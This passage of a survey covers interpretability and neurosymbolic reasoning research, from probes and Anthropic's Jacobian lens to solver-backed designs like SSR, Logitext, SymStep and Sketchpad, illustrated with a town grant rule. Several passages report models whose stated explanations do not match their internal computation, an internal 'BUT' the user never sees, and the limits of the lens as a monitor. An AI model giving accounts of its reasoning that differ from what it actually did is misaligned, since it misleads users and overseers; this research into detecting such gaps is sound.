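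Two studies from 2026 show that probes can read information from a network that the network makes little use of. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) covers transformers trained on sequences of balanced brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could read the depth of nesting, a distance and the bracket due to close next, but removing the corresponding directions from the residual stream had comparatively little effect. Blocking attention to the matching open bracket caused a sharp drop in accuracy over long distances, so relying on probes alone would have misidentified the mechanism.

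Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that reads truth and falsehood in Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small Google model. They split the model's internal vectors into thousands of simpler features, then ranked the features both by their weight in the probe and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. The two rankings shared only about 12 percent of their top features. Removing the shared features changed up to 27 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for features that only the probe relied on and 1 percent for random ones. The gap is probably smaller than this, because when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 percent.

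### Tracing single answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied whether a model that answers a two-step question immediately really takes two steps. They built a more readable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced which of its features affected which others. They then tested the result by changing the same features in the real model.

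One of their prompts was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the traced path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model used an intermediate step, but it also used a parallel shortcut that did not depend on that step.

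They also found parts that the model reuses. To add 36 and 59, it estimated that the sum was near 92, separately computed that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 must end in 5, and combined the two results to get 95. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model processed astronomical tables and journal citations. In the citations, the model had to add the volume number to the year before the journal's founding to predict the year of publication. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is some evidence against Arkoudas and Batzoglou's view that nothing in these models' reasoning is modular, though the reused part is only one entry in an addition table.

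When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Its explanation did not match its computation. (Whether written reasoning drives the answer is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their examples show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

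### How the Jacobian lens works

A more general approach is to look for a common format in which the model keeps its intermediate results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which the brain's many specialised processes share information through a small common store whose contents people can report. The researchers therefore looked for vectors that make a model more likely to use a particular word, now or later.

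Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes four steps to compute:

1. Take the residual vector h at some layer ℓ and position t in a text, and consider a tiny change to it. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at position t and at every later position t′.
2. For tiny changes, this effect is linear. A matrix called the Jacobian records how much each number in the final vector moves when each number in h moves.
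3. Average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 sample texts.
4. Apply the averaged matrix to any vector from layer ℓ, then apply the model's own output step, which scores every token in its vocabulary.

In symbols, the averaged matrix is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

and the readout is

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

where W is the matrix the model uses to score tokens, norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words for each layer and position.

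Averaging across texts matters because it keeps only the vector's general tendency to promote the word "spider" and removes any effects specific to a single text. Including later positions matters too, because the model may not use the word until much later, if at all.

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own vector at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a definition that allowed any mixture of these vectors would include almost every possible vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding positive amounts of only a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Any vector in the network can then be split into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation in the vectors.

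The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. They become meaningful about 38 percent of the way through, and from about 92 percent onward they mainly show the next word the model will write.

### A sum in three steps

The clearest example is the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Claude Opus 4.5 answers correctly without writing out any steps. The researchers tracked the ranks of the intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, in the lens readout at the final token. All three are absent for roughly the first third of the layers and then rise together. They reach first place in the order a person would calculate them, with 21 at about 71 percent of the depth, 42 about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 only in the last layers.

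Reading these numbers with the lens doesn't show whether they affect the answer, so the researchers also replaced parts of the network's internal state. They found that each number affected the answer at about the depth where the lens showed it.

### Swapping the intermediate step

To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues take the lens vectors for both, say "spider" and "ant", and put them side by side in a matrix V. They compute how much of each the residual vector contains, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. They then exchange the two amounts and write the result back:

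h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

The swap changes h only along these two directions. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. After the swap, it answers 6. Neither "spider" nor "ant" appears in the prompt or the answer.

They repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to the answer that matched the replacement in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

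Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider" for "ant") took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"). This counts against the possibility that the vector for "spider" already contains some "8" and the swap simply inserts a new answer, because then both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

A second experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the vector. On 90 two-step prompts, the researchers built a vector for each hidden concept without using the lens. For "China", they averaged the model's internal vectors over various prompts that implied China, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into its J-space part, which held roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variation, and the remainder. Then they swapped each part separately:

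| What they swapped | Answers that changed to fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The last two rows show that changing the remainder affected the answer mostly because later layers then rewrote the J-space to match. When the researchers prevented that rewriting (last row), the effect almost disappeared.

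Many swaps still failed. The lens vector may miss the direction the model uses for a concept, so these failures don't show that the later layers ignore the intermediate step 30 or 40 percent of the time. In a related test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question. The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words, and failures were concentrated in cases where the lens had hardly detected the original concept.

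The same paper gives an example of information that is readable during every task but used in only some. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 had "Spanish" in its J-space whatever the task. When the researchers swapped this for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

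### What a model can do without its J-space

If the J-space is a component for reasoning, removing it should damage reasoning and leave simpler abilities intact. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, removing the ten most active lens vectors at each token across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for any word the unmodified model was about to write, because removing those might only have stopped it from giving the answer.

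Even the heaviest removal barely affected performance on sentiment classification, grammar judgements, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage, but accuracy on two-step inference fell to near zero. Performance on summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact.

Performance on school mathematics problems held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps store intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold. The component therefore probably matters most when a model answers without a chain of thought. Reasoning models can keep an intermediate conclusion in at least two places, the J-space and the written steps, and the lens shows only the J-space.

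The grant office's task is hard to classify in advance. Deciding Ana's case takes several logical steps, but a model could also treat it as a familiar sort of classification and bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues write that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest defining "automatic" tasks as those a model can still do after the J-space is removed. That definition makes it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space, so the evidence has to come from tasks that people classified beforehand.

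### What the lens misses

The lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly identify a concept that takes several tokens. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words. The readout is also an unordered list, so if it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how they are related. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader, and the researchers don't know whether these are noise or real content. They also haven't found what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They consider the lens useful for monitoring models but don't claim it is sufficient, partly because a well-practised bad habit might run outside the J-space.

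Anthropic studied its own models here, so outside opinions are useful, though Anthropic invited these. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They are especially struck that the structure emerged in training without anyone designing or directly rewarding it. They also list differences from the brain. The J-space has no dedicated units, because its neurons also carry everything else. A transformer has no loops within a single pass through its layers, while loops sustain the brain's workspace.

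They also objected in their first draft that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of content into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 percent of the way through the network, the vector jumped to one country or the other. This is somewhat relevant to reasoning, because logic needs discrete values, such as whether or not an applicant is employed. Dehaene and Naccache note that the J-space's activity is "spiky", as one would expect if a continuous system were imitating discrete symbols.

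Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, believes that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate values. He argues from first principles that a model computing (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass needs to hold 7 somewhere, and that a shared format is efficient if many parts of the network produce and use the same concept.

In Nanda's own replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, several experiments worked, including one with hidden concepts in other languages, but the arithmetic and poetry tests failed, perhaps because of experimental error or a weaker model. On two-step facts, swapping the hidden concept had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always had more. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly "France" plus "capital city", the model can get the answer by adding the two vectors, without taking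 two steps. The difference in depth on Claude counts against this explanation for Claude, but the question is still open for Qwen. The strongest evidence that the J-space is a place for reasoning therefore still comes from one company's models.

### Validity and plausibility point in similar directions

A model can hold the right concepts in working memory and still reason badly. A reasoning module has to judge whether a conclusion follows from the premises separately from whether it is true. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested whether models do this, using 1,280 syllogisms about familiar categories. One valid argument with a false conclusion is "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats." An invalid one with a true conclusion is "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines."

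They define the content effect as the accuracy a model gains when plausibility happens to agree with validity. If A is accuracy on a group of arguments, then

CE = ½[(A_valid, plausible − A_valid, implausible) + (A_invalid, implausible − A_invalid, plausible)]

A content effect of 0 means plausibility makes no difference, and 1 means it decides every judgement. When Qwen2.5-32B answered at once, it accepted all the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 60.9 percent of those with implausible ones. It rejected 98.0 percent of the invalid arguments with implausible conclusions but only 67.5 percent of those with plausible ones. The two gaps are 39.1 and 30.5 points, so the content effect, which is their average, is about 0.348.

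| Model | Content effect, answering at once | Content effect with chain of thought | Accuracy, answering at once | Accuracy with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.096 | 81.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.014 | 86.5% | 96.7% |

To look for the cause inside the network, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a validity vector by taking the model's average internal vector when it was about to answer "valid" and subtracting the average when it was about to answer "invalid". They computed a plausibility vector the same way, using "true" and "false" answers about single statements. They then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors was between 0.48 and 0.64. The validity vector's similarity was only 0.10 to 0.13 with one control concept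 and slightly negative with the other, harmlessness. The low figure for harmlessness makes it less likely that the vectors just encode a favourable answer of any kind.

The similarity also affects the model's judgements. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility vector reversed a large share of its validity judgements, and doing the same with the validity vector reversed a large share of its truth judgements. Across the models and prompts in the study, the content effect tended to be larger when the two vectors were more similar.

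For the grant office, the danger is that a model will accept a faulty argument that a 70-year-old qualifies because it is plausible that she deserves support. A solver cannot make this mistake, because plausibility does not affect its result. The same bias could still affect the translation if a language model writes the formula.

Chain of thought greatly reduces the bias but doesn't seem to separate the two directions, which remained about as similar when the model used it. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't explain why, but written steps may give the model another way to reach the right answer. They also reduced the bias directly by adding a vector for the difference between the two tasks. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 but raised accuracy only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. Most of the errors remained but were spread more evenly between plausible and implausible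 conclusions, so a low content effect alone doesn't show that a model reasons well.

### Is reasoning located in one type of matrix?

In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) propose that the output projection is the most important part of the model for reasoning, and perhaps the only important part. Each attention operation ends with this matrix, which turns the information gathered into an update to the residual stream.

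The researchers first compared ordinary models with versions trained further on worked reasoning. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the output projections had changed at least twice as much as any other type of matrix. They then copied only the output projections from a small reasoning model into its ordinary counterpart. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the number of correct answers rose from 2 to 6, close to the reasoning model's 7. Copying other parts reduced the number to zero. The result is striking for such a crude change, but the gain was only four problems, and it disappeared in models with 7 billion parameters.

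For larger models, Shao and Wu used training instead. They took a 32-billion-parameter model that solved 5 of the 30 problems and trained its output projections, its input and output layers, and some scaling parameters. The resulting model solved 11, as many as when they trained every parameter. But on a set of hard science questions it scored 52.0 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for full training and 48.5 percent for the original model. They also left out an important control, which was to train a similar number of parameters elsewhere while keeping the output projections fixed, so training other matrices might have worked just as well.

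Their removal test has a similar gap. They set the output projections in 26 of the 64 layers to zero and found that the model could still hold a sensible conversation. They concluded that conversation depends on other parts of the model. But they did not report whether the damaged model could still reason, which they need to know to support their hypothesis. Zeroing an output projection also switches off that layer's whole attention update, so the test cannot separate the effect of this matrix from that of the rest of attention.

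Even if the claim were right, it would do little to help someone looking for a module. Every layer has an output projection, and knowing that reasoning depends on these projections doesn't give anyone a conclusion to read or a step to check.

### Is the emergent component distinct, checkable and respected?

The J-space is the best candidate so far for a reasoning component. Removing it damages some abilities and spares others, which is good evidence that it has a specialised role. But it shares its neurons with the rest of the network, so an engineer can't extract it and test it alone. It also works more like a notepad than a solver, holding values such as 21 and 42 while other parts of the network carry out the operations that turn one into the next.

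This makes it very hard to check. The list 21, 42, 49 fits the intended calculation, but 42 could also have come from 8 + 34. In Ana's case, a readout might contain "resident", "retired", "over" and "qualifies". These words would fit both the correct grant rule and the version with misplaced brackets, so no program could tell from them whether the conclusion followed. Nanda makes the general point that the lens finds variables but mostly misses the algorithm that connects them. The validity study adds a reason to want a check, because the network's signal for "this follows" overlaps with its signal for "this is true".

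The swaps show that later layers often use what the J-space holds, but the final answer doesn't have to agree with it. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, using the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. If "BUT" was an objection, which is a matter of interpretation, the user never saw it.

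The same method could help explain why the models in the previous section wrote faulty proof steps that they rejected when shown those steps alone. Anthropic reports that when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, the word "ERROR" appears in its J-space. Researchers could look for similar words as a model writes a faulty step. If they appear, the model has probably detected the error and failed to act on it. If they don't, the test is inconclusive, because the lens misses some of what a model represents.

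An office that runs an open-weight model could use the lens more modestly, to choose what to test. Nanda's group built a working version from 25 short texts, and Nanda considers the tool better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. If "pensioner" or "deserving" ranked high just before the model decided a case, the office would have good reason to write pairs of test applications that differ only in age and have the same correct decision. The model's decisions on those pairs would then be the evidence of whether age affects the outcome.

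## Choosing the kind of module

None of the structures that researchers have found inside trained networks produces a conclusion that a program can check. If the grant office needs such a conclusion, it has to add a component. The available designs differ in what they record, how much of it a program can confirm, what they cost and, most importantly, which questions they can handle.

### An outside solver fed by the model

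The simplest design attaches a solver to an unmodified language model. Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM established this approach in 2023. The model translates the whole question into formal statements in one go, and a solver or prover works out what follows. Anyone can read the formal statements, and the verdict can come with a certificate. But *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao et al., 2026) points out that a single mistake in the translation spoils the whole attempt, and the system gets no chance to correct it.

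Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, try to make the pattern more forgiving. Their system, SSR, handles a yes-or-no question like this:

1. The model translates the text into formal facts and rules, and the question into a statement q.
2. A filter replaces malformed lines with blanks. If it has to blank more than one line, or q itself, the system gives up on the solver and answers by ordinary chain of thought.
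3. The solver tests whether the remaining statements can all be true together. If they can't, it keeps the compatible subset with the largest total weight.
4. The solver tests those statements together with q, and then together with ¬q. If only one of the two is possible, that is the verdict.
5. If both are possible, the solver looks for a missing fact that would settle the question. The model then judges whether the text or common knowledge supports that fact. If it does, the system uses it, and otherwise the answer is "unknown".

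The weights in step 3 can all be equal, or they can reflect the model's confidence:

w(φ) = exp(−H(φ))

Here H(φ) is the model's average uncertainty per token while writing the statement φ. When a mistranslation conflicts with a correct statement, the mistranslation will therefore tend to survive if the model wrote it with less uncertainty.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 produce more answers but weaken the guarantee. Suppose Ana's file omits whether she already receives the grant, which leaves her case open after step 4. In step 5, the model might infer that most applicants don't receive the grant yet, and the system would approve her based on a fact nobody supplied. A grant office would do better to switch off step 5 and write to Ana.

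Wang and colleagues tested SSR on 200 questions from each of four sets. Two of the sets show where a solver helps (all figures are percentages):

| Test set | Model | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5 | 89.0 | 98.9 |
| ProofWriter | GPT-4o | 74.0 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| FOLIO | GPT-4o | 70.5 | 76.1 | 75.2 |

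ProofWriter consists of short generated sentences that are easy to translate. FOLIO has long, complicated sentences that often rely on unstated background knowledge, and the solver adds only a few points there. The gains on ProofWriter may be overstated, because the researchers capped the model's output at 1,000 tokens, which probably cut short the reasoning of a model like DeepSeek-R1. Still, the contrast makes sense, because an outside solver suits questions whose facts and rules are all in the text and have a clear formal version.

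### Repairing contradictions among the model's beliefs

Some questions come with no rule book or file, so the facts have to come from the model. A designer can still use a solver by building a graph of the model's "beliefs", meaning the statements it endorses when asked. The system starts from a possible answer and repeatedly asks the model what would support each statement, recording the model's confidence in each statement and inference. A solver then finds which beliefs to give up so that the rest are consistent, while losing as little total confidence as possible.

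For example, a model might endorse these four statements about Ana:

| Statement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Ana is over 65 | 0.95 |
| Ana meets the other conditions | 0.90 |
| Anyone over 65 who meets the other conditions qualifies | 0.90 |
| Ana does not qualify | 0.60 |

These statements can't all be true. The penalty for dropping the last one is 0.60, and the penalty for dropping any other is at least 0.90, so the solver drops the last one and the system's answer is that Ana qualifies.

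The graph lets a reader see which beliefs the answer depends on, but the solver only checks that these beliefs are consistent. If the model had been 97 percent confident that Ana doesn't qualify, the solver would have thrown out a true statement instead. Building the graph also takes many calls to the model for each question. The design makes most sense for general-knowledge questions, where nobody has a better source of facts than the model. The grant office has the town's rule and Ana's file, so it has little reason to rely on the model's beliefs about either.

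### Rules that are only partly formal

Suppose the town extends the grant to people with "serious caring duties". If C stands for having such duties, the rule becomes

Q ↔ R ∧ (E ∨ O ∨ C) ∧ ¬G

A solver can work with this formula, but nobody can write a complete formal definition of "serious". *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) presents a language called Logitext for such documents. A policy writer marks each clause with a variable and writes out the logic that connects the clauses, but leaves the clauses in English. A language model then judges whether each clause is true in a given case, and a solver called Z3 combines the judgements to decide the case.

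The two kinds of reasoning can alternate. In one content-moderation policy, a message is an immediate threat only if it "expresses a violent or genocidal intention". The solver first works out from earlier judgements whether the message counts as violent or genocidal, and the model uses that result when it judges the quoted clause. A system that translates everything once and then runs the solver can't do this.

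The solver guarantees only that the decision follows from the clause judgements. That is still useful if Ben, the unemployed 40-year-old from the earlier example, appeals against a rejection. The office can show him that the rejection depended entirely on C, and a clerk can recheck that judgement.

Logitext can also work backwards, from the rule to example cases. The solver proposes a combination of true and false clauses that satisfies the rule. The model writes a text to match, checks it against each clause and revises it for a fixed number of rounds. If the text still doesn't match, the solver rules out that combination and proposes another. The new grant rule has seven combinations under which someone qualifies, because R must be true, G must be false, and at least one of E, O and C must be true. A tester could use Logitext to generate a sample application for each. On the researchers'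 much longer moderation policies, GPT-5 alone missed more than 99 percent of the valid combinations that Z3 could list. Newer models may do better, but a solver can list all the combinations quickly.

The results for deciding cases are mixed. In a rerun with 50 or 100 examples per task, Logitext beat a model prompted with a few worked examples on seven of ten legal and general tasks. It scored 83 percent against the prompted model's 76 on a question about court jurisdiction, but 33 percent against 72 on one about supply-chain disclosures. The rerun did not yet include the content moderation tasks, which were the most favourable to Logitext but had only 12 examples each.

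Oh and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. Sometimes the model misjudged a single clause in a case it got right when it read the whole text at once. In other cases, the person marking up the document had treated a list of examples as requirements. The damage from a misjudged clause depends on its place in the formula. If the model wrongly classifies Ana as employed, the result doesn't change, because she qualifies by age, but if it wrongly classifies her as already receiving the grant, she is denied it.

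### Checking each step as it is written

Usmanova and colleagues designed SymStep so that the model makes one small claim at a time instead of translating the whole problem. It is mainly for grid puzzles, in which a few people each have a different pet, job and drink, and the solver must work out who has what. The model writes a line such as "Alice, pet, Cat". A small program keeps a grid of the values still possible for each person. If "Cat" is still possible for Alice, the program accepts the claim and crosses the cat off for everyone else. If that leaves someone with only one possible pet, the program fills it in. If that leaves someone with none, the program reports the contradiction and the model revises its claim.

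This makes every step explicit and easy to check, but the check is weak. The grid starts with every option open, and a clue enters it only if the model writes it as a claim. If a clue rules out a dog for Alice but the model has never entered that, the program will accept "Alice, pet, Dog". Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that a made-up claim can pass if it contradicts nothing accepted earlier. To check that each step follows from the clues, the system would need a formal version of them, which brings back the translation problem.

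A second version, SymStep+G, also gives a hint after each step, directing the model to the undecided item with the fewest remaining options, for example "Blake's drink must be coffee or juice". On 14 puzzles with Claude Haiku, a small model, SymStep solved 12, SymStep+G solved all 14, and chain of thought and Logic-LM solved none. Logic-LM's zero is odd because it scored between 62 and 92 percent in the tests of SSR on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen model. Here Logic-LM required Haiku to write a complete solver program for each puzzle, which is harder. A parsing fault may also explain some of the zeros, since Usmanova and colleagues say that their baseline scores for a larger model need redoing with a corrected output parser.

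A further experiment shows that the gain from SymStep+G came from its hints, which gave 100 percent on their own, compared with 72 percent for checking alone. Once the model knew where to look next, it mostly made correct claims, so the checker seldom had anything to reject. A buyer who reads "verified steps" in a product description could easily credit the gain to verification instead.

The hints don't always help. On six scheduling puzzles, SymStep solved five and SymStep+G four, apparently because the hints distracted the model from working in a natural order. The model already got all 15 questions from a law-school admission test right when it answered directly. The test sets had only 6 to 35 problems, so the results suggest little more than that the design suits puzzles with many interlocking constraints. The design also needs a separate model call for each step. The next section covers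 the alternative, letting the model finish its reasoning before anything checks it.

### A learned verifier

*Deliberative Reasoning Network* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with questions where a familiar association suggests the wrong answer. In one of its puzzles, a city lies in a South American country known for skiing and wine. Several clues suggest Chile, which is west of the Andes. But the last clue says the Andes are an hour's drive due west of the city, so the city must be east of them.

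For each possible answer, their network keeps a vector that represents its current belief and updates it on each of several passes over the evidence. After the last pass, another part of the network computes an uncertainty, σ², from the final belief and the evidence, and the system chooses the answer with the lowest σ². An engineer can print the belief after every pass and σ² at the end, so the network looks much more like a reasoning module than an ordinary classifier does.

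However, σ² means whatever training has made it mean. The main part of the training objective is to minimise

σ²_true + Σ max(0, m − σ²_j)

where σ²_true belongs to the correct answer, each σ²_j belongs to a wrong one, and m is a fixed margin. Training therefore pushes the number down for correct answers and up for wrong ones. If we call −σ² a "score", this is a network that learns to give right answers higher scores. Nothing in the formula makes σ² measure contradictions in the evidence. It might do so, or it might respond to some pattern in the wording of wrong answers, as the small networks in earlier sections did.

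So a learned verifier needs the same evidence as any other network. It should be tested on new kinds of problem, with reworded questions, and with the decisive clue changed to see whether the answer changes too. Xu and colleagues report that attaching a verifier to Mistral-7B, a small language model, raised its accuracy from 20 to 80 percent, but they used only ten handcrafted problems. A separate network that they trained on their own puzzles scored 87.4 percent on new puzzles from the same collection, compared with 72.2 percent for a standard classifier. The same network scored about 30 percent on LogiQA and ReClor, two public sets of four-option logic questions, which is only slightly better than guessing.

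A learned verifier can handle questions that nobody knows how to formalise, and it takes fairly little compute to run. It could provide a good second opinion, but it can't produce a certificate that an answer is correct.

### Exact parts built into the network

The designs so far attach something to the model's text. Another approach puts the component inside the network, where it can use the model's internal vectors directly. OccamLLM, a system that Dugan, Jimenez Beneto and colleagues (2024), in *OccamLLM*, built around Llama 3 8B, does arithmetic this way. Before each new token, it takes these steps:

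1. Llama reads the text so far and produces an internal vector at every layer.
2. A small trained network, the decoder, combines these vectors and gives a probability to each of ten operations, such as addition, division and square root.
3. An ordinary program picks out the most recent numbers in the text.
4. A symbolic component applies the most probable operation to those numbers.
5. A second small trained network, the switch, produces a number between 0 and 1. If it is above 0.5, the system writes the calculated result, and otherwise it writes Llama's next token.
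6. The system adds the output to the text and starts again.

If the text says that a woman had 6 apples and bought 7, the decoder should choose addition and the switch should turn on where the total belongs. If the text then says she ate 2, the decoder should choose subtraction.

OccamLLM answered 9,000 arithmetic problems without an error. GPT-4o with a tool for running code missed 3 of 1,800 and used over 50 times as many tokens. The built-in design is therefore fast, and it never runs code that a model has written. But only step 4 is exact by construction. If the decoder chooses addition for the eaten apples, the system will add correctly and give the wrong answer. Choosing the operation is a small translation problem, and it is harder to inspect here than with an outside solver because it happens in vectors.

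Other built-in components are approximate. *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a solver that can sit inside a network as a layer and learn the rules of a puzzle from solved examples. The solver replaces true and false with continuous vectors so that training can adjust it, and it finds an approximate solution. It solved 98.3 percent of new Sudoku puzzles without being given the rules, while a conventional solver that has the rules solves all of them.

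In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023) found that SATNet's apparent ability to solve Sudoku from pictures of the digits depended on training code that leaked each digit's correct label. When they removed the leak, accuracy on picture puzzles fell to 0 percent, while the result on puzzles given as symbols held up. Without the leaked labels, the system couldn't learn which picture stood for which symbol, although the SATNet layer could still learn how the symbols constrain each other.

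*Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes TransNAR, a system in which a transformer reads from a second network that has learned to carry out 30 classic algorithms, such as sorting. This improved accuracy by more than 20 points on several families of algorithm when the problems differed in size from those in training, but it didn't help on tasks that involve searching a list for a position. The system also needs each problem as a graph as well as in words. Someone has to supply that graph, so the hardest part of translating the problem happens outside the system.

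A more recent design shows that a learned component can be exact in one special case, when it has few enough possible inputs to test them all. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a small model to do pencil-and-paper arithmetic on a grid. At each step, the model gets the name of the operation and sees only three cells of the grid. For addition, two of the cells each hold one of ten digits or a blank, and the third shows whether there is a carry, so there are 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible inputs. All the operations together have 2,446. Mohsenvand tested every one, and the model got them all right.

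This guarantees correct steps for numbers of any length. If the first step is right, the next input is one of the 2,446, so the next step is right too, and so on. Mohsenvand proved this argument in Lean. He also proved that the argument fails when each step can read all the earlier steps, as in a chain of thought, because a model can then pass any finite set of tests and still make a mistake on a longer problem.

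Rounding could still cause errors, since the same network gives slightly different scores on different hardware. On the laptop that ran the model, the correct output scored at least 3.02 points higher than any other on the network's internal scale, so it remains the highest if every score moves by less than 1.51. The Lean proof doesn't cover the few hundred lines of ordinary code that lay out each problem and move the view.

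In a comparison on 220 long sums and products, Sketchpad got all of them right, and GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right without tools. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its correct ones. Sketchpad trades speed for certainty, taking about seven seconds for a typical division. A version of Sketchpad that also holds a conversation lost 5.8 points on school word problems.

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) writes arithmetic circuits directly into a model's weights instead of training them. On six-digit arithmetic, this gave 100 percent accuracy in one model and 99.17 percent in another. The second model reached 100 percent when its circuit ran at higher numerical precision. An exact design can therefore make mistakes when the hardware rounds its numbers, so it needs testing in the form that users will run.

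The grant rule would suit Sketchpad's method well, because a learned component that saw only R, E, O and G would have 16 possible inputs, and the office could quickly test them all. But a solver already handles those 16 cases, and nobody can list all the letters that applicants might send. Built-in components seem most useful for small operations that come up constantly in the middle of other text, which so far mostly means arithmetic.

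### Sending only suitable questions to the module

An office receives requests for opening hours as well as grant applications, so the system needs a way to select which questions go to the module. Karpas and colleagues' early design used a small neural network as a router. Another option is to let the language model call tools itself, but it may fail to call one when needed or call it incorrectly.

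Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, used a router instead of the model to choose how to solve each question. Their system runs Phi-4-mini, a small language model, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The router labels each piece of a question with one of 12 types, such as number, operator or name, and keeps at most 15 labels. For example, "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. Four simple pattern-matchers, learned in advance, then test whether this sequence looks like logic, algebra, arithmetic or a word problem. Logic, algebra and arithmetic go to exact solvers, and word problems go to the model. Anything that fits no pattern is treated as a word problem.

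The researchers tested the router on 100 new prompts, 25 of each kind. One of the alternatives was Program-of-Thought, in which the model writes a Python program to solve the problem. The other was an agent that could call the same solvers as the router. All figures are percentages:

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, up to 512 tokens per word problem | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98.3 |
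| Router, up to 30 tokens per word problem | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 78.0 |
| Program-of-Thought | 96 | 88 | 16 | 88 | 72.0 |
| Tool-calling agent | 95 | 76 | 59 | 5 | 58.7 |

The headline 40-point gap between the router and the agent comes partly from giving the model more tokens to work out word problems, which is unrelated to routing. With the 30-token limit, the router's lead shrinks to about 19 points. The comparison is cleaner without word problems, where the router scores 100 percent, the agent about 77 and Program-of-Thought about 67. The agent often failed to call the logic solver. This is decent evidence that a small model shouldn't choose its own tools, though a larger one might choose much better.

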